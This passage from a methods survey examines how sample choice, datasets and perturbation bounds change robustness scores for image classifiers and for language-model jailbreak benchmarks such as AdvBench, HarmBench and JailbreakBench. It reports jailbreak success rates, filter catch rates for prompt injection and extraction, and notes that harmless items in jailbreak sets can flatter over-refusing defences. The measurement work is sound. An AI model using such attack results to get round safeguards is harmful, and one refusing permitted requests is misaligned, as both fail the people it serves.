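| ViT-L to ViT-B, MI-FGSM | 84.6% | 78.4% | 91.2% |
| ViT-L to AlexNet, PGD | 34.2% | 1.7% | 88.2% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, CW | 16.7% | 0.8% | 55.8% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, CW | 15.0% | 1.7% | 48.6% |

In the top row, the gap between the hardest and the most fragile images is about 45 points, or more than 30 standard errors. The gap is much smaller for MI-FGSM, which fooled ViT-B on most images of either kind, so the choice of images could affect the result less. The last two rows show a real reversal like the one in the invented example. VGG-16 is easier to fool than ResNet-50 on all images together and on the fragile ones, but harder on the hardest tenth.

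In their introduction, Ozbulak and colleagues promise a case study in which the choice of images leads to a misleading conclusion. The closest thing to it is an experiment in which they added random noise to the images or changed their contrast. The predicted label changed on at least one model for 9,615 images and stayed the same for the other 9,410. PGD images made from these two groups had completely different transfer rates, so the attack would look strong or weak depending on which group was used to test it. The experiment shows how such an error could happen, but not that any published conclusion was wrong for this reason.

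Ozbulak and colleagues also tried removing images from both ends of the difficulty ranking, which cut the largest difference between random samples from 12.5 points to 7.6. However, the score then describes only images of medium difficulty, and a real attacker can still use the fragile ones that were removed.

### Images that are easy to defend

All seven of those models were undefended, but Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) had already studied defences in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr, 1,000 for each ImageNet class, and kept the 434,337 that three classifiers all labelled correctly. They called an image robust if all three classifiers still labelled it correctly under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by 1% of its range. Only 15,554 of the images, or 3.6%, were robust.

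Pestana and colleagues chose the robust images because they survived an attack on three classifiers, so a high score for those classifiers under the same attack proves little. The result for MobileNet is better evidence because MobileNet was not used to select the images. Under that attack, with no defence, its accuracy was 0% on a set of non-robust images and 55.4% on a set of robust ones.

The next experiments tested two defences that process an image before the classifier sees it. BaRT applies a random series of transformations, and ResUpNet is designed to remove the attacker's changes. Each test set had 5,000 images, and the figures are for ResNet-50 under the same PGD attack.

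| Share of attacked images classified correctly | BaRT | ResUpNet |
|---|---|---|
| Three sets of non-robust images | 11% to 12% | 22% to 35% |
| Three sets of robust images | 97% to 98% | 85% to 87% |

ResUpNet is clearly better on the non-robust images and clearly worse on the robust ones. This is probably because ResNet-50 classified nearly all the robust images correctly under this attack without a defence, so adding one could do little except lower accuracy. With no attack, ResNet-50 labelled 98.3% of one robust set correctly with BaRT but only 83.9% with ResUpNet. When the attacker could change pixels by twice as much, the robust images needed defending, and ResUpNet was better on them too.

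The choice of random subset made little difference to ResNet-50's accuracy under FGSM, a simple one-step attack, which was 7.4%, 6.7% and 7.8% on three random ImageNet subsets of 5,000 images. Pestana and colleagues write that some defence papers had hand-picked clean images and reported accuracy near 100%, though they name none. They also cite an argument for removing images that the model already gets wrong, which is that any attack on them "succeeds", so they can't show whether a defence works. Removing them is reasonable if the researcher reports it, but each model then has a different test set unless the researcher keeps only the images that every model gets right.

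Later work suggests that how hard an image is to attack depends largely on the image rather than the attack method. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) measured difficulty as the size of the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer, and found that different attack methods ranked images in almost the same order. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) found that easy and hard images could be told apart during an attack on five defended models. To save computation, the paper's attack drops the images that look hardest and uses its remaining budget on the others.

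*OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) predicts difficulty without using the target model. Its measure adds up the texture inside the main object, because images with small objects and weak texture tend to be easier to attack. The study ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and attacked the 10% rated easiest. The average attack success rate was 13.4 points higher than for randomly chosen images. On six models trained to resist attacks, it was 12.2 points higher, so the effect persists when the model has a defence. However, some of the increase may not be due to the attacks. The formula counts every wrong answer after an attack as a success, including on images the model would have got wrong anyway, and small, faint objects are hard to classify.

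### Subsets in jailbreak research

Requests to language models also differ in difficulty. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 24 harmful requests in each of 11 categories. With no attack, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 1.6% for violent crimes to 20.3% for sexual content. A subset of the three lowest categories would have scored 3.5%, and a subset of the three highest would have scored 18.6%. With jailbreaks, the same subsets would have scored closer together, at 16.4% and 20.0%. The scores under attack are rough because the automated judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe in the developers' comparison with human labels.

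Beyer and colleagues found subsets of 40 to 159 requests in jailbreak papers. Scores on these subsets are subject to chance error, and the mix of requests is unknown. Researchers take subsets to save computation, to concentrate on harder requests or to drop badly written ones, but Beyer and colleagues report that many papers describe the selection poorly or not at all. Readers then can't tell whether a low attack success rate (ASR) reflects a good defence or an easy set, or whether the defence was trained on some of the test requests.

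A score from an undocumented sample may also reflect a lucky draw. If an attack succeeds on 30% of all 520 AdvBench requests, its success rates on random samples of 50 would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the lowest of ten such rates would average about 20%. When a paper gives only the final score and the sample size, readers can't tell whether the researchers drew one sample or ten.

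Testing on a subset saves the original researchers money but can cost the field more overall. Beyer and colleagues point out that anyone who wants a fair comparison with an earlier result may have to retrain the models and rerun every older method on a new selection. Two groups that each draw 100 of HarmBench's 400 text requests at random will have only about 25 in common.

Jailbreak researchers have partly solved this problem by reusing the same 50 requests from AdvBench. Nguyen and colleagues trace this subset to the 2023 paper that introduced the PAIR attack and selected the requests to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) adopted the subset for that reason, and also because a full run was expensive and earlier papers had used the same requests. It also needed GCG attack prompts for comparison, which were unavailable and expensive to regenerate. *For Research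 Purpose Only* (November 2026) still calls the 50 requests the most common benchmark for attacks that have no access to a model's internals. It adds 80 requests from HarmBench to check whether its conclusions carry over.

Sharing a subset makes papers easier to compare, since every method faces the same mix of requests, but it doesn't make the mix representative. Researchers have also reused these 50 requests for three years and may have tuned their attacks and defences to them. The full AdvBench set is not an ideal reference either. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reports that AdvBench's creators picked the requests by hand without a formal system of categories, labelled them as harmful themselves and reported no measure of agreement between labellers. It is therefore unclear what wider set of requests even a random sample of AdvBench would represent.

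### Filters, duplicates and quotas

A written selection rule is better than an unexplained choice, but it can still change the score. *OTTER* (2026) ran all 520 AdvBench requests through OpenAI's moderation tool and kept the 457 that the tool flagged as harmful. The tool now flags many more of these requests than it used to, so the same rule would have produced a smaller set in an earlier year. To repeat the selection, another researcher needs the list of 457 requests or the exact version of the tool. If an attack succeeded on half of the 457, its success rate on all 520 could be anything from 44% to 56%, depending on its results on the 63 excluded requests.

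Removing duplicates can change the score substantially. For example, a set of 100 requests might include 20 near-copies of one request. If an attack succeeds on all 20 copies and on 16 of the other 80 requests, the ASR is 36%. With only one copy kept, the ASR is 17 out of 81, or 21%. The smaller set is better if the copies are an accident of how someone wrote the dataset, but the larger one could be better if attackers make that request much more often than the others. For a hand-written set like AdvBench, the number of copies is poor evidence of what attackers ask for.

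Category quotas set in advance how many items come from each category. Chao and colleagues gave JailbreakBench ten categories, based on OpenAI's usage policies, with ten harmful requests each. Quotas stop a subset from filling up with, say, malware requests, but they do little to reduce chance error. In the MLCommons results without an attack, differences between categories account for less than 4% of the variance between individual responses. Quotas don't affect the variation within categories, so equal quotas would shrink the standard error by only about 2%. Weighting the categories equally is also a decision about what the score should mean, because nobody has shown that people make the ten kinds of request equally often.

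Maple and colleagues used a detailed rule to select requests for the MLCommons benchmark. They started with about 12,000 requests and tried them on 12 models. They kept a request only if at least two models gave an unsafe response, which they took as evidence that it could lead to harm. They ranked the remaining requests by how many models responded safely and kept the top 75 in each category. Two people then chose 24 of the 75 in each category, preferring short, clear requests that were easy to rewrite as jailbreaks.

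This rule excludes every request that all 12 models handled safely and favours requests on which exactly two of the 12 (17%) failed. Without an attack, 11.1% of the eight tested models' responses were unsafe, but that figure is partly a product of the rule and is not an estimate for the original 12,000 requests. The rule suits a benchmark that measures how much worse models do under attack, because a request that most models refuse leaves room for them to get worse. Because Maple and colleagues published the rule, readers can work out whether it raises or lowers the reported rates.

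HarmBench leaves out ambiguous requests that would be harmless in some contexts, according to *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025). This makes responses easier to judge, but the score then gives little information about how a model handles borderline requests.

### Fixed development and full splits

Beyer and colleagues prefer that everyone run the full dataset, but offer their small fixed development split as a fallback when that would take too many resources. For example, testing 20 versions on 100 requests and then running the best one on 410 others takes 2,410 attacks per model, compared with 8,200 for running every version on the 410.

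The two parts should not overlap if researchers also train or tune on the small one. A defence trained on a dataset's requests looks stronger on those and similar requests than it would elsewhere. Beyer and colleagues therefore also want separate splits for training and testing, and new held-out test items at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. New items would limit the tuning that has probably affected the 50 AdvBench requests, but scores from different quarters would no longer be comparable unless someone reran the older defences. Maple and colleagues separated tuning from testing on a small scale, using about 15 requests to choose their attack settings and leaving those requests out of the results.

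Beyer and colleagues also want each benchmark's documentation to state which claims each split can support, so that results on the small split don't become the norm. AdvBench suggests that this risk is real, since its 50-request subset began as a convenience and became the standard test.

HarmBench has had a fixed split since 2024, but researchers don't always use it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained a defence on 100 requests sampled from HarmBench and tested it on another 100. The two samples did not overlap, which protects against the most direct kind of leakage. But a score on a new sample of 100 is not directly comparable with one on the 410 official test items, or with one on the 80 that *For Research Purpose Only* used. Publishing the identifiers of the chosen items would take almost no effort and would at least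 let other groups run the same test.

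## The same defence on different image datasets

Moving a defence to a different dataset usually changes its score far more than drawing a new sample from the same dataset. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) gives a fairly clean example. The paper uses adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images, and adds millions of training images made by an image generator. The table shows results for one network design, WideResNet-28-10, trained separately on each dataset. The attack was AutoAttack, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

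| Dataset | Content | Classes | Images in the standard test set | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 10 | 10,000 | 67.31% |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers | 10 | 26,032 | 64.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 100 | 10,000 | 38.83% |
| TinyImageNet | Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 200 | 10,000 | 23.40% |

With test sets this large, the standard error is at most about half a point, so chance cannot explain a range of 44 points. Scores fall partly because some datasets are harder even without an attack. Ordinary accuracy was 92.44% on CIFAR-10, 72.58% on CIFAR-100 and 53.62% on TinyImageNet. The attack also removed a larger share of accuracy on the harder datasets. Accuracy under attack was 73% of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, just over half on CIFAR-100 and 44% on TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet network also trained on only one million generated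 images, compared with 50 million for SVHN, so its score might rise with more.

MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, is much easier. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained the same seven-layer network adversarially on three datasets and tested it with AutoAttack. Each dataset's standard test or validation set has 10,000 images.

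| Dataset and bound | Accuracy with no attack | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 (about 25 steps out of 255) | 99.47% | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 (about 76 steps) | 99.43% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% |

The network scored more than twice as high on MNIST as in the harder CIFAR-10 test, even though the attacker could change each MNIST pixel by more than nine times as much.

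The RobustBench tables that Croce and colleagues maintain include a transformer network, XCiT-L12, trained with the same recipe on three datasets. It scored 57.58% on CIFAR-10 and 35.08% on CIFAR-100, where attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and 47.60% on 5,000 full-sized ImageNet photographs, where the limit was 4/255. The smaller limit, rather than an easier dataset, may explain why the network scored higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100.

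### Scores at different bounds

The same problem affects the best scores in those tables, which are 73.71% for CIFAR-10 and 42.66% for CIFAR-100 (10,000 images each, at 8/255) and 59.68% for ImageNet (5,000 images, at 4/255). Even the CIFAR-10 record depends on which attacks count. *VanillaBench* lists MeanSparse as the most robust network, with 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the RobustBench tables put it second, with 73.10%. The scores probably differ because RobustBench also accepts results from outside attacks and aims to list the best known figure for each model, which can be lower than the AutoAttack one.

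A larger bound can never raise adversarial accuracy, because the attacker can still make every change that the smaller bound allowed. How far accuracy falls depends on the size of the smallest change to each image that would alter the classifier's answer. That size differs between classifiers, so no general formula converts a score at 4/255 into one at 8/255.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed that the bound can even reverse a ranking. They attacked small CIFAR-10 networks, each trained differently, on the full 10,000-image test set. The table gives their error rates as adversarial accuracy.

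| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| KW (minimises a provable limit on the loss) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR + AT (adversarial training plus wide margins) | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| MMR-UNIV (wide margins for several kinds of change) | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also proved that such reversals can follow any pattern. For any two separate lists of bounds, one can construct a dataset and two classifiers so that the first classifier does better at every bound on one list and the second does better at every bound on the other. They recommend plotting accuracy over the whole range of bounds. Of 22 robustness papers they checked from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single bound.

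Using one bound for every dataset would hold attackers to the same limit, but the scores would often be uninformative. At 8/255, MNIST scores would cluster near 100%, since the network above still reached 98.97% at a bound three times as large. By contrast, *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reported that robust ImageNet models do not withstand changes as large as those researchers use on CIFAR. Each dataset therefore has its own customary bounds. These are useful for comparing defences on that dataset, but they make it hard to tell how much of a difference in scores between datasets comes from the images.

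### Classes, distances and pixels

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the easiest pair to compare, because their images are the same size and researchers use the same perturbation bound. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so an attacker has 99 wrong answers to aim for instead of nine. It also has only 500 training images per class instead of 5,000, and the comparison can't separate these two effects. The number of classes alone is a poor guide to the score. *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), reports that splitting a broad class such as "animal" into "cat" and "dog" may improve robustness, because images within a narrower class have more in common.

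Another possible cause is the distance between classes. Risse and colleagues measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest two images from different classes were 0.88 apart in MNIST, 0.27 in both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and 0.07 in a set of German traffic signs.

These distances limit what any classifier can achieve. If two images from different classes are a distance $D$ apart, the image halfway between them differs from each by at most $D/2$ in every pixel. When the bound is $D/2$ or more, the attacker can turn either image into this halfway image, which the classifier can't assign to both classes. Perfect adversarial accuracy is therefore impossible once the bound reaches about 0.44 on MNIST, 0.135 (34 steps out of 255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.035 (9 steps) on the traffic signs. Defending against a bound of 0.3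 is possible on MNIST, but that bound is far too large for the traffic signs.

This limit does not explain the low CIFAR-10 scores. The usual perturbation size of 8/255 is less than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 limit, while 0.3 is about two-thirds of the MNIST limit. If distance were the main cause, CIFAR-10 should be easier than MNIST. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet also have the same smallest distance but very different scores. The smallest distance depends on a single pair of images, so it may not be representative of typical pairs. Xiong and colleagues note that researchers have no standard way to measure how well separated the classes in a real dataset are.

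Resizing the same pictures tests the effect of image size more directly. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, shrank and enlarged MNIST images and trained networks on each size. Without a defence, the networks trained on the smallest images, 14 by 14 pixels, withstood attacks best, with one exception. Pan and Zufelt suggest that small images give an attacker fewer pixels to change or stop the network from relying on unimportant detail.

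The effect changed when they added defences that compress or smooth an image before classification. Larger images then tended to do better against small changes, because smoothing destroyed too much of the smallest ones. At bounds up to 8/255, one smoothing defence damaged the 14-by-14 images more than the attack did. At 16/255, the smallest images often did better again. A compression defence tuned on one image size may therefore look much better or worse on a dataset with a different image size.

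Pan and Zufelt also found that contrast affects both attacks and compression defences. One possible reason is that halving an image's contrast halves the differences between its pixels, so a change of 8/255 becomes as large relative to those differences as a change of 16/255 was before. MNIST has very high contrast, since most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

### How much training data robustness needs

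Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proposed that CIFAR-10 scores may instead be low because the dataset is too small. A network trained adversarially on MNIST reached about 90% adversarial accuracy on new images, close to its accuracy on the training images. On CIFAR-10, a network learned to resist attacks on almost all its training images but on only 47% of new ones. Its accuracy on new images with no attack was about 87%, so it was mainly its robustness that failed to generalise.

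They used a simple mathematical model to show how this can happen. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d$ numbers that stand for pixels:

$$x=y\,\theta^*+\sigma z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the average image of the $+1$ class, with entries of typical size 1, and $z$ is random noise, independent for each pixel. The noise level $\sigma$ can be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in a large image the noise in one pixel can be much larger than the signal.

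A learner can estimate $\theta^*$ by averaging $n$ training examples, after reversing the sign of those labelled $-1$. The estimate $\hat w$ has an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each pixel. The learner then labels a new image $x$ by the sign of $\hat w\cdot x$, a weighted sum of its pixels. Without an attacker, one training example is enough for 99% accuracy, because the weak signals in the $d$ pixels add up while the errors mostly cancel.

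An attacker can stop the errors from cancelling. By moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the most harmful direction, the attacker shifts the weighted sum by

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\hat w_i|\;\lesssim\;\epsilon\,d\left(1+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

The signal contributes only about $d$, so the classifier is safe if $\epsilon(1+\sigma/\sqrt n)$ is well below 1. If $\epsilon$ is small and $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, this requires on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ training examples.

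Schmidt and colleagues proved that a better algorithm can't remove this need for more data. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack of almost 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values and an ImageNet image at the usual size has 150,528, or 49 times as many. For the same $\epsilon$, the $\sqrt d$ factor makes the data requirement seven times as large. The formula can't be used to calculate how many photographs a real network needs, because its constants are unknown and neighbouring pixels in photographs are not independent.

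A second model shows why MNIST may be an exception. Its pixels are all exactly $+1$ or $-1$, and each matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One training example is again enough without an attacker, but a classifier that uses a weighted sum needs many more to withstand attacks. If the classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$, it erases every change smaller than 1, and one example is enough even under attack. Since MNIST images are nearly black and white, Schmidt and colleagues added such a rounding step to an MNIST network. This alone gave nearly the best robustness known at the time for a bound of 0.1. Rounding would destroy much more of the information that a CIFAR-10 network needs, because photographs contain many intermediate shades.

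Later scores support the claim that more data helps. The RobustBench tables list a 2020 method by Gowal and colleagues with and without extra training images, both on the WideResNet-70-16 network design. At 8/255, the extra images raised adversarial accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.03% to 36.88% on CIFAR-100. Researchers now generate training images in large numbers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used up to 50 million for CIFAR-10, a thousand times the number of real training images. Accuracy still falls under attack, from 93.68% to 73.71% for the best CIFAR-10 network in the tables.

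Xiong and colleagues found that most research on these causes examines one property at a time, often in simplified models like the two above. In real datasets, the properties change together. For example, shrinking an image reduces the number of pixels but can also bring the classes closer together. The evidence therefore shows that several properties matter, but not how much each contributes to the gap between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 scores.

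### From MNIST to harder datasets

In the mid-2010s, researchers often tested defences only on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed that this could be misleading. They examined ten detectors, which are designed to flag altered images rather than classify them correctly, and defeated all ten. Most of the detectors that had worked on MNIST failed on CIFAR-10. One of them relied on the edges of MNIST images, which are almost always black. Attacks tended to change those edges, which made altered images easy to recognise, but photographs have no such blank border.

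Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to design attacks for the particular defence and to use harder datasets than MNIST. The advice about datasets clearly affected research into image classifiers. RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard, and Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024), in *From Attack to Defense*, write that recent research has favoured ImageNet over both MNIST and CIFAR. The RobustBench entries suggest a slower move to ImageNet. *VanillaBench* found only 30 models for ImageNet, less than a third as many as for the main CIFAR-10 bound. CIFAR-10 has largely replaced MNIST as the convenient first test, probably because robust training on ImageNet takes far more computation.

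Research on backdoors has changed less. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model during training so that a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, later makes it misbehave. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found that good results on easy datasets did not carry over to realistic ones. These findings are only indirect evidence about defences against altered test images, because defences against tampered training data work differently.

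### Rankings across datasets

If every defence lost the same number of points on a harder dataset, researchers could still use an easier one to choose between them. The RobustBench tables allow a rough check, since they list 28 defences that can be clearly matched across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the same network design and a bound of 8/255. The Spearman rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.86, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

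That correlation is high, but it comes largely from differences between defences that are already clear from one dataset. The 28 defences range from 50.72% to 70.69% on CIFAR-10, and the best ones use more data or larger networks, which helps on both datasets. Among the 16 defences between 56% and 62%, the correlation is only about 0.3. This is partly due to chance, since many of those scores are less than half a point apart, and any correlation tends to fall when the range is narrow. But researchers usually compare a new defence with others of similar strength, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

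Some reversals are much too large to be chance. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 from Pang and colleagues scored 61.04% and the XCiT-L12 transformer scored 57.58%, but on CIFAR-100 the transformer scored higher, with 35.08% against 31.08%. All three XCiT networks in the tables rank much higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Leaving them out raises the correlation for the other 25 defences to 0.94, which suggests that rankings are more stable among similar kinds of network.

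Far fewer methods can be compared across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Seven appear in both tables, and the next table gives the best score for each.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (10,000 images, 8/255) | ImageNet (5,000 images, 4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (2024) | 73.10% | 58.92% |
| Robust Principles (2023) | 71.07% | 48.94% |
| MixedNUTS (2024) | 69.71% | 58.50% |
| Data filtering (2024) | 58.09% | 40.60% |
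| XCiT recipe (2022) | 57.58% | 47.60% |
| Robustness library (2019) | 49.25% | 29.22% |
| Fast adversarial training (2020) | 43.21% | 26.24% |

The rank correlation between the two datasets is 0.93, and two pairs of neighbours change places. This correlation is weak evidence about the methods, because most of them used different networks on each dataset. For example, MixedNUTS combined two large modern networks on ImageNet, which may be why it overtook Robust Principles by almost ten points. The only four entries with the same network design in both tables keep the same order, but three of them are different sizes of XCiT.

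Melis and colleagues found a clearer case of a changed ranking. They compared methods by certified accuracy, the share of images that a program can prove the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Unlike a score from an attack, this is a lower limit on the true adversarial accuracy. SortNet, which uses a specialised network design, came last on MNIST at both perturbation bounds and last on TinyImageNet. It came first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.39% against 35.84% for the runner-up, but second from last on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so its success depended on the bound as well as the dataset.

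Researchers who introduce a method usually report that its advantage holds on every dataset they tried. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, for example, reports consistent gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But the size of the advantage can vary widely. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), a new training method beat an established one, TRADES, by 1.12 points on CIFAR-100 but by only 0.29 points on SVHN. Both comparisons were at 8/255, though the network differed between datasets. A typical SVHN score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the SVHN result is weak evidence of any advantage. Papers like these are also a favourable sample, because a method that does better on one dataset and worse on another is harder to publish.

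The strongest evidence that rankings stay the same across datasets concerns ordinary accuracy. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different in content. They trained well-known network designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Each design's improvement over earlier ones was also strongly correlated between the two datasets. However, absolute accuracy often falls sharply after much smaller changes to a dataset.

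This finding probably applies only partly to accuracy under attack. The correlations of 0.86 and 0.93 suggest that large improvements transfer. But ImageNot kept the scale of ImageNet, whereas moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet changes the image size, the number of classes, the amount of training data and usually the bound. Attackers also look for any weakness in a defence, and some defences depend on a feature of one dataset, as the rounding step and the detector for black borders did on MNIST. RobustBench contains few defences of this sort, because it ranks classifiers rather than detectors and admits only defences that standard attacks can test reliably. Its fairly stable rankings are therefore weak evidence of how a new kind of defence, tried on only one dataset, would perform on others.

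## The same defence on different language-model test sets

Testing a language-model defence on a different set of requests can change its score by tens of points, as much as changing the dataset can for an image-classifier defence.

Few papers report results on several of the standard sets with one model and one procedure. *JailBound* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open-weight model, and gives ASRs for initial prompts and for two variants of its attack, High-Value and Safety-Sensitivity. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last row shows how often those two models failed with no defence, as judged by a single classifier for every response.

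| Model and prompts | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, initial prompts (*JailBound*) | 0.9% | 7.0% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, High-Value | 61.9% | 37.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Safety-Sensitivity | 71.8% | 24.0% | 54.5% |
| Two smaller models, fixed prompts (Bayoumi and colleagues) | 0.7% | 2.2% | 34.0% (Qwen), 21.7% (Llama) |

In the first and last rows, the HarmBench rate is 17 to nearly 50 times the AdvBench rate. Under the Safety-Sensitivity attack, the AdvBench and JailbreakBench rates differ by 48 points. AdvBench has the lowest rate of the three sets before the attack and the highest under it, so it is not consistently the easy set or the hard one.

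A test set is nearly useless for comparing defences if the undefended model's ASR on it is very low. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped AdvBench and JailbreakBench because the undefended models refused almost everything in them. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a halving of the ASR from 0.7% to 0.35% would take about 6,700 requests per defence, 13 times as many as AdvBench contains. Detecting a fall from 34% to 17% would take only about 100.

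In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave 13 open models the requests from five benchmarks (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT, HarmEval, HEx-PHI and ForbiddenQuestions) without any jailbreak, and scored every response with all five benchmarks' judges. With the same judge, a model's rate of unsafe responses typically had a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points across the five sets of requests. Changing the judge had a larger effect, 15.5 points, but they call that comparison suggestive because they tested 13 models.

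### Whether rankings change

Bayoumi and colleagues compared their defences only on HarmBench, so their results don't establish whether the defences would rank in the same order on another set. In *JailBound*, the Safety-Sensitivity attack has a higher success rate than the High-Value attack on AdvBench, but a lower one on HarmBench and JailbreakBench. However, the percentages are consistent with samples of about 110 requests per set, and at that size a 10-point difference on AdvBench could easily be chance.

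Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models under 20 combinations of requests and judge, leaving out one judge that labelled nearly everything unsafe. Google's Gemma-2 always ranked among the three safest, and two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed always ranked among the four least safe. The rankings of the models in between varied much more: one model adapted for finance shifted by nine places, and another finance model and a medical one shifted by six each. These shifts combine the effects of changing the requests and changing the judge. They matter because someone choosing a model is more likely to be comparing two mid-ranked models than one of the safest with one of the least safe.

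The clearest reversals among defences come from filters, which flag inputs that look malicious. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran two of Meta's filters, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin also trained a probe, a simple classifier whose input is a language model's internal activity while the model processes the prompt. The table shows the share of each kind of input that the filters flagged.

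| Input | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 69.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 71.2% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 66.7% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100.0% | 15.2% | 79.2% |
| Harmless prompts (lower is better) | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% |

Each filter comes first on at least one kind of attack. The probe's lead on jailbreaks and injections is partly due to its looser threshold, since it also flagged the most harmless prompts. Differences in threshold can't explain why the ranking of the two Meta filters reverses, because LlamaGuard flagged more harmless prompts than PromptGuard 2 but caught fewer jailbreaks and many more direct requests. Researchers who tested both on AdvBench alone would probably recommend LlamaGuard, while those who tested them on jailbreaks would recommend PromptGuard 2.

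### What the requests ask for

Some requests that test sets label as harmful are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that an earlier jailbreak study had written to break the usage policies of major AI companies, with ten requests in each of 16 categories. That study reported that, with no attack, compliance ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%. One of the adult-content requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering them would not break the policies under any reasonable reading.

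The set also includes the ten political requests mentioned earlier, of which Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two allowed. The original study reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in this category, over 80% of the time. The OpenAI policy probably in force at the time banned campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular groups. Many of the ten requests are phrased as questions about whether the model *can* do something, and don't name a candidate or campaign. Llama 3 responded to a request for a candidate's policy proposals by asking for more details. It refused the one clear violation, a question about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

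If the judge counts every answer as a success, harmless requests raise the score just as easy items do in the earlier formula for a mixed set. If a quarter of the requests are harmless and 90% of those are answered, a defence with an ASR of 10% on the harmful ones scores 30%, and one with 20% scores 37.5%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. If the weaker defence also refuses half of the harmless requests it would otherwise answer, its score falls to about 26% and it appears to be the better of the two, because including harmless requests in a jailbreak set improves the relative score of a defence that refuses too much.

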